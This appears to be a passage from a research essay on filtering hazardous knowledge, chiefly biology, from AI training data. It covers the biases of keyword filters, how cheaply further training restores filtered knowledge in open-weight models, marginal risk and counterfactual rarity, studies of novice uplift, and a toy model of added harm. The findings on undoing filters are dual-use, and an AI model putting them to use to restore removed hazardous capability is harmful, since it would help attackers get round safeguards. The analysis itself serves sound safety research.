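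The list also removed some groups' writing more often than others'. Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate which variety of English each page was in. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed, including discussions of same-sex marriage. The software's labels are rough, since it was trained on tweets and census data, but differences this large are unlikely to come from labelling errors alone. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to filter web text.

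A frequency filter would probably have removed even more of the same writers' work. Only 0.07% of C4's pages were in African American English after filtering, and the removal rates imply that the share before filtering was about 0.11%. A rule that dropped the rarest varieties of English would have removed nearly all of the African American English.

Similar problems persist in newer filters. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they describe. Removing harmful content also made vulnerable groups less visible in the data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters, including a list of sexual terms used for C4, on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, this list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning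 transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.

Human readers in the audit would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. This figure is approximate because only two students read the sentences, and the sample favoured cases where the automated systems disagreed. The four filters also often missed private information, which none of them was designed to find.

A keyword list for dangerous biology could have a similar side effect. Someone writing about life with a child who has microcephaly may use several terms on O'Brien's list, and the general tests in that study would not show whether the model had become worse at helping such families.

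### What it costs to undo a filter

A filter for an open-weight model also has to withstand attempts to restore the knowledge it removed. Maiwald and colleagues measured the effects of filtering on the ESM-2 family of protein models. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data, and hardly changed how well the models predicted other proteins. A much narrower filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data. In the 650-million-parameter model, the narrower filter still had more than 60% of the broad filter's effect on viral proteins.

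Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but even the largest model, with three billion parameters, needed less than $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and measured predictions about proteins, which fall far short of the ability to cause harm. Still, a cost this low would not deter a determined attacker who has the data.

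Estimates for language models vary widely. Shilov and colleagues withheld biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it took to restore performance. It took 85 million tokens after a filter that removed only biology articles, and 92 million, only about 8% more, after a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model that had learned biology and then gone through an unlearning procedure needed just 13 million.

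Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that far less text can restore a filtered model's performance. They removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. After further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a book, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They searched for the training settings that restored performance fastest, which probably explains part of the difference from the 85 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment.

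One book cannot contain most of what a model would learn from a fifth of a large corpus. The filtered model had probably learned a good deal of medicine from the remaining text, and learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers may account for some of the improvement. Restoring the average loss is therefore easier than restoring every missing fact. If laboratory detail had been filtered out of a model's training data, a book on general virology might restore the model's ability to write fluently about viruses without restoring that detail.

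Glarou and Jaggi also tested a way to make relearning harder. Every 50 training steps, they took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed medical documents. The model then needed about 20 times as many tokens to catch up with the unfiltered one as without these steps, and its general performance changed little. The total was 2.09 million tokens, which is still only about twenty books. The method also makes classifier errors more harmful, because it trains the model to predict harmless documents badly if they were removed by mistake.

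Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100, because a training run of 10,000 steps, the number O'Brien's models withstood, takes about ten hours on a single high-end processor. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be harder, and note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. Collecting truly hazardous material could take even more expertise. Getting the data is much easier for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases.

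## Public availability and the harm a model adds

Removing data from a model may achieve little if an attacker can download the same data from a public database. The best argument for linking rarity with hazard is that a model adds the most danger when it supplies information people could not easily get elsewhere, and that information found in few documents is usually harder to get.

### The argument from counterfactual rarity

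The argument has four steps:

1. The harm someone does by sharing information depends on how potent it is and how few people have it or soon would (its counterfactual rarity).
2. Anything that everyone can find has almost no counterfactual rarity, so sharing it again does almost no further harm.
3. Information that appears often in a training corpus is easy to find, and information that appears rarely is hard to find.
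4. Among equally potent facts, a model therefore adds the most harm by supplying those that are rare in its training data.

In this version of the argument, someone must first judge from the content which facts are potent, and frequency then helps to rank them. Cruder versions fail because a fact can be rare but harmless. The number of steps in a demolished lighthouse is one such fact, and this version doesn't count it as hazardous because it has no potency.

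Biosecurity researchers Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that information poses a high risk only if it significantly increases someone's capacity to cause harm beyond what widely available information already allows. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the piece hardest to discover is the most hazardous because it brings an attacker closest to a solution. Withholding a piece that everyone already has would not make the puzzle harder.

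### Baselines in risk assessment and law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to compare a model with a base case, which is what people could do without the model. For weapons, the usual base case is an internet search. The risk the model adds to the base case is called its marginal risk.

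*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) used this standard to criticize a paper on AI and pandemics for not comparing the risk from AI with the risk from information on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the evidence available by the end of that year and concluded that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack beyond what internet access already allowed.

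The estimate of how much harm a model adds depends on what the model is compared with. Raman and colleagues warn against comparing new models only with existing ones, because each release would then raise the baseline for the next. If each new model were 10% riskier than the last, ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰), even though each increase would look small.

*California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced models, avoids this problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that the public could also get, in a "substantially similar form", without using any foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's model gives it too.

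US export controls make a similar exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* generally exempts unclassified technology once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread, for example in an open library or through a subscription that anyone can buy. But the regulation still controls some files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. Such a file replaces much of a gunsmith's skill, which may be why public access does not exempt it.

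Under both the Californian law and the export regulation, whether information is public does not depend on how many copies exist. A manual in one open library is as public as one on ten thousand websites. These rules therefore support the idea that availability matters, but not measuring it by frequency. They also mostly treat information that anyone could get as if everyone had it.

### Why public information can still do harm

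A person who wants to cause harm has to find a workable method among many bad ones. In *Information hazards*, Bostrom calls this a "vast search task" and defines an attention hazard as the risk created merely by pointing to especially potent ideas or data, even if they are already known. For example, a country's enemies learn where to look from a public debate about its worst weaknesses.

Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples of harm that came from something governments had said openly. Japan inferred from the Geneva Protocol's repudiation of biological weapons that Western powers considered them useful, and went on to develop and use its own. Decades later, US concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. A model could have the same effect by picking out one promising method from thousands of public ones, however often each appears in its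 training data.

The danger of sharing public information also depends on who is looking for it. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, easily discovered facts are fairly safe to share, because such attackers probably know them already. If there are many unskilled attackers, sharing even such facts can be risky, because many of those attackers would not have found them alone. Developers of a chatbot with millions of users have to allow for unskilled attackers.

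In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult biosecurity-related questions and computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with only the internet were right about 5% of the time, while those who could also use models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right over 17% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4.

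Experts had answered four of the question sets using the internet, with 15 to 30 minutes per question, and novices with models outscored the experts on three of them. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the models as well as they could have.

The 5% score does not show how much of the difficulty came from finding information. Some answers may not have been online, and novices may have found others without understanding them. In one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave the novices the published paper that described the method, so they didn't have to search for it, and expected this to reduce the measured benefit of having a model. But the overall result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that internet access makes a model's help redundant.

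### What publication added in three cases

Three disputes in biology show how hard it is to judge what a publication adds. In the first, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported in 2001 that they had made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way. Another Australian group replied that scientists could have predicted the result from what they already knew.

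If that group was right, the finding had low counterfactual rarity, at least among virologists. Lewis and colleagues still think it gave a motivated attacker a large part of what they would need. No paper had stated the result before 2001, whether or not experts could have predicted it, so counting documents could not settle this disagreement.

Ten years later, two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. A US advisory board first recommended withholding the methods, then reversed that recommendation by 12 votes to 6. According to Lewis and colleagues, each mutation in one of the altered viruses occurred in natural strains, but no single strain had all of them. The new information was the combination, which could not have been found by counting how often papers mentioned each mutation.

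US secrecy rules account for this possibility. Barack Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and if that association or relationship itself meets the standards for classification. The order covers only government information, but the same reasoning applies to a model that assembles scattered public facts into a plan. California's law may allow the same distinction, since scattered facts are arguably not a "substantially similar form" of a finished plan.

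In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They published their findings but kept the genetic sequence out of public databases, which limited how many groups could develop a treatment or check the danger. Other laboratories later received samples and got results that contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The discoverers had withheld the sequence because they thought the toxin was potent, and the sequence's rarity made it harder to find out that they had overestimated the danger.

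### Skills that documents do not teach

A person can have every relevant document and still fail in the laboratory. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for "things that we know but cannot tell", such as the feel of a delicate manual technique. During the Cold War, Western physicists could not reproduce some published Russian results, and succeeded only in the 1990s after watching the Russians do the experiments.

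Engel-Glatter recounts this episode in *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu* to argue that withholding the flu methods would not have reduced the threat of bioterrorism, because novices lacked the skill to use them and experienced virologists could work them out from textbooks, though with a delay. The argument applies less clearly to people in between, such as a biology graduate with good general training but no experience with viruses. A delay might be enough to make them give up.

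*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggests that AI laboratory assistants could help more with some kinds of tacit knowledge than with others. They would help little with muscle memory. They could help more by supplying knowledge divided among specialists in different fields, and small adjustments that scientists could put into words but rarely write down.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, October 2026) ranks laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills.

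Historical cases give mixed evidence on how much of the skill needed to build a weapon can be put into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that much of it can, citing the Norwegian extremist Anders Breivik, who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), he had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on online sources. But making explosives is not the same as growing a pathogen. Engel-Glatter notes that the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo failed to produce and spread biological agents despite having ample money, modern equipment and members with graduate training.

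The most direct evidence comes from a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus, with goals but no instructions. Half had only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models with their safety filters off. In the model group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

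So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial does not rule out a substantial benefit. Raman and colleagues advise developers to run a larger study when such a range overlaps an intolerable level of risk.

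Some commentators took the result as proof that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalyzed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the one task they examined, participants first had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked.

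Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, while 12 out of 56 would be 21%. The models had frequently given wrong advice, so lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed. But the 29 may have been the more capable participants, so the others might not have done as well even with correct advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

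The trial also gives some reason to doubt that models help most with rare information. The clearest benefit was in growing human cells, a routine skill covered by many manuals and videos. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Novices may need help finding, following and correcting even common instructions. Both groups also lacked muscle memory, which training text does not contain and filtering therefore cannot remove.

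### Whether document counts measure counterfactual rarity

Even if counterfactual rarity determined how much harm a potent fact could add, a developer would still need to estimate that rarity, and an estimate based on a count of training documents can be too high or too low.

Experts share much of their knowledge privately. Engel-Glatter points out that published methods sections are short, so researchers commonly exchange fuller protocols or visit one another's laboratories. A technique familiar to a thousand specialists could therefore appear in one public document or none, and counting documents would make it look rarer than it is.

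A single web page can also make information available to everyone. If the discoverers of the botulinum toxin had deposited its sequence in a public database, that one record would have given every laboratory in the world access to it. Copying the record to a thousand other websites would have increased its appearances in training data a thousandfold but hardly changed who could get it. How easily people can find a page depends more on whether a search engine ranks it highly and whether they know what to search for than on the number of copies.

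Deduplication removes even the limited information that training counts give about public availability. Suppose 3,000 websites have copied the same instructions for making a poison, while a single obscure website has instructions for another. After exact deduplication, each set of instructions appears once in the training data. A developer can save the original counts, but they still partly reflect how often website owners copy one another.

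Counts also go out of date, because a corpus contains nothing written after its collection date. A flaw in banking software might appear in one forum post on the day the developer collects the data and in many newspapers a week later.

Frequency still provides some evidence despite these errors. A fact stated in 10,000 independent documents is almost certainly easy for an educated person to find, so high frequency is fairly good evidence that a fact is not counterfactually rare. Low frequency is much weaker evidence that a fact is counterfactually rare, because a fact stated in only one document may be a closely guarded secret, common knowledge among specialists, or available to anyone who knows where to look.

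### A model of added harm

The argument from counterfactual rarity also leaves out whether the model can supply the fact at all. Large models learn and recall common facts more reliably than rare ones, so rarity reduces the chance of a correct answer as well as the chance that the user could get it elsewhere. For facts of equal severity, a simple model combines these effects:

added harm = L × R × N

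L is the chance that the model learns the fact, R is the chance that it recalls the fact if it has learned it, and N is the chance that the user would not get the fact otherwise. The numbers below are invented:

| Fact | L: learned | R: recalled | N: not obtained otherwise | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Middling | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Common | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

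The middling fact adds the most harm. The model is 7.2 times as likely to supply it as the rare fact (0.72 against 0.10), while the chance that the user needs the model is lower by a factor of only 1.8, so the middling fact adds four times as much harm. The model is 1.25 times as likely to supply the common fact (0.90) as the middling one, but the user is only a tenth as likely to need the model for it, so the common fact adds an eighth as much harm as the middling one.

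With these numbers, a developer who removed only the rare fact would eliminate about 18% of the added harm (0.09 out of 0.495), compared with 73% for removing only the middling fact.

The peak in the middle depends on the abilities of the model and its users. Suppose that a stronger model has a 0.9 chance of learning the rare fact and a 0.9 chance of recalling it, and always supplies the other two. Alternatively, keep the original model but suppose that its users struggle to find or understand public information, so that N is 0.95 for the rare fact, 0.9 for the middling one and 0.8 for the common one. Added harm then becomes:

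| Scenario | Rare | Middling | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.045 |
| Stronger model | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Less capable users | 0.095 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

When the model is stronger, the rare fact adds the most harm, as the argument from counterfactual rarity implies. If a model learned and recalled everything, L and R would both equal 1 and only N would matter, so the argument becomes stronger as models improve. When users are less capable, the common fact adds the most harm, because its public availability does little to help them.

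Web search can also move the peak, because L and R matter less when a model can look up a fact it never learned.

The example also assumes that the facts are equally severe. Even with the original numbers, the common fact would rank first if it were more than eight times as severe as the middling one, or if more than eight times as many people asked about it. The second condition is plausible because people can only ask about things they have thought of.

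Multiplying the averages also assumes that users who are good at getting answers from a model are no better than others at finding information without it. In practice, the same people are probably good at both. Suppose that half the people who ask about the middling fact are skilled, with an R of 1.0 and an N of 0.1, while the other half have an R of 0.6 and an N of 0.9. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.5, but the added harm is

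0.9 × (1.0 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) / 2 ≈ 0.29

instead of 0.36. The middling fact still ranks first, but by less. This correction matters less for the other two facts, because almost nobody could find the rare one alone and almost everybody could find the common one.
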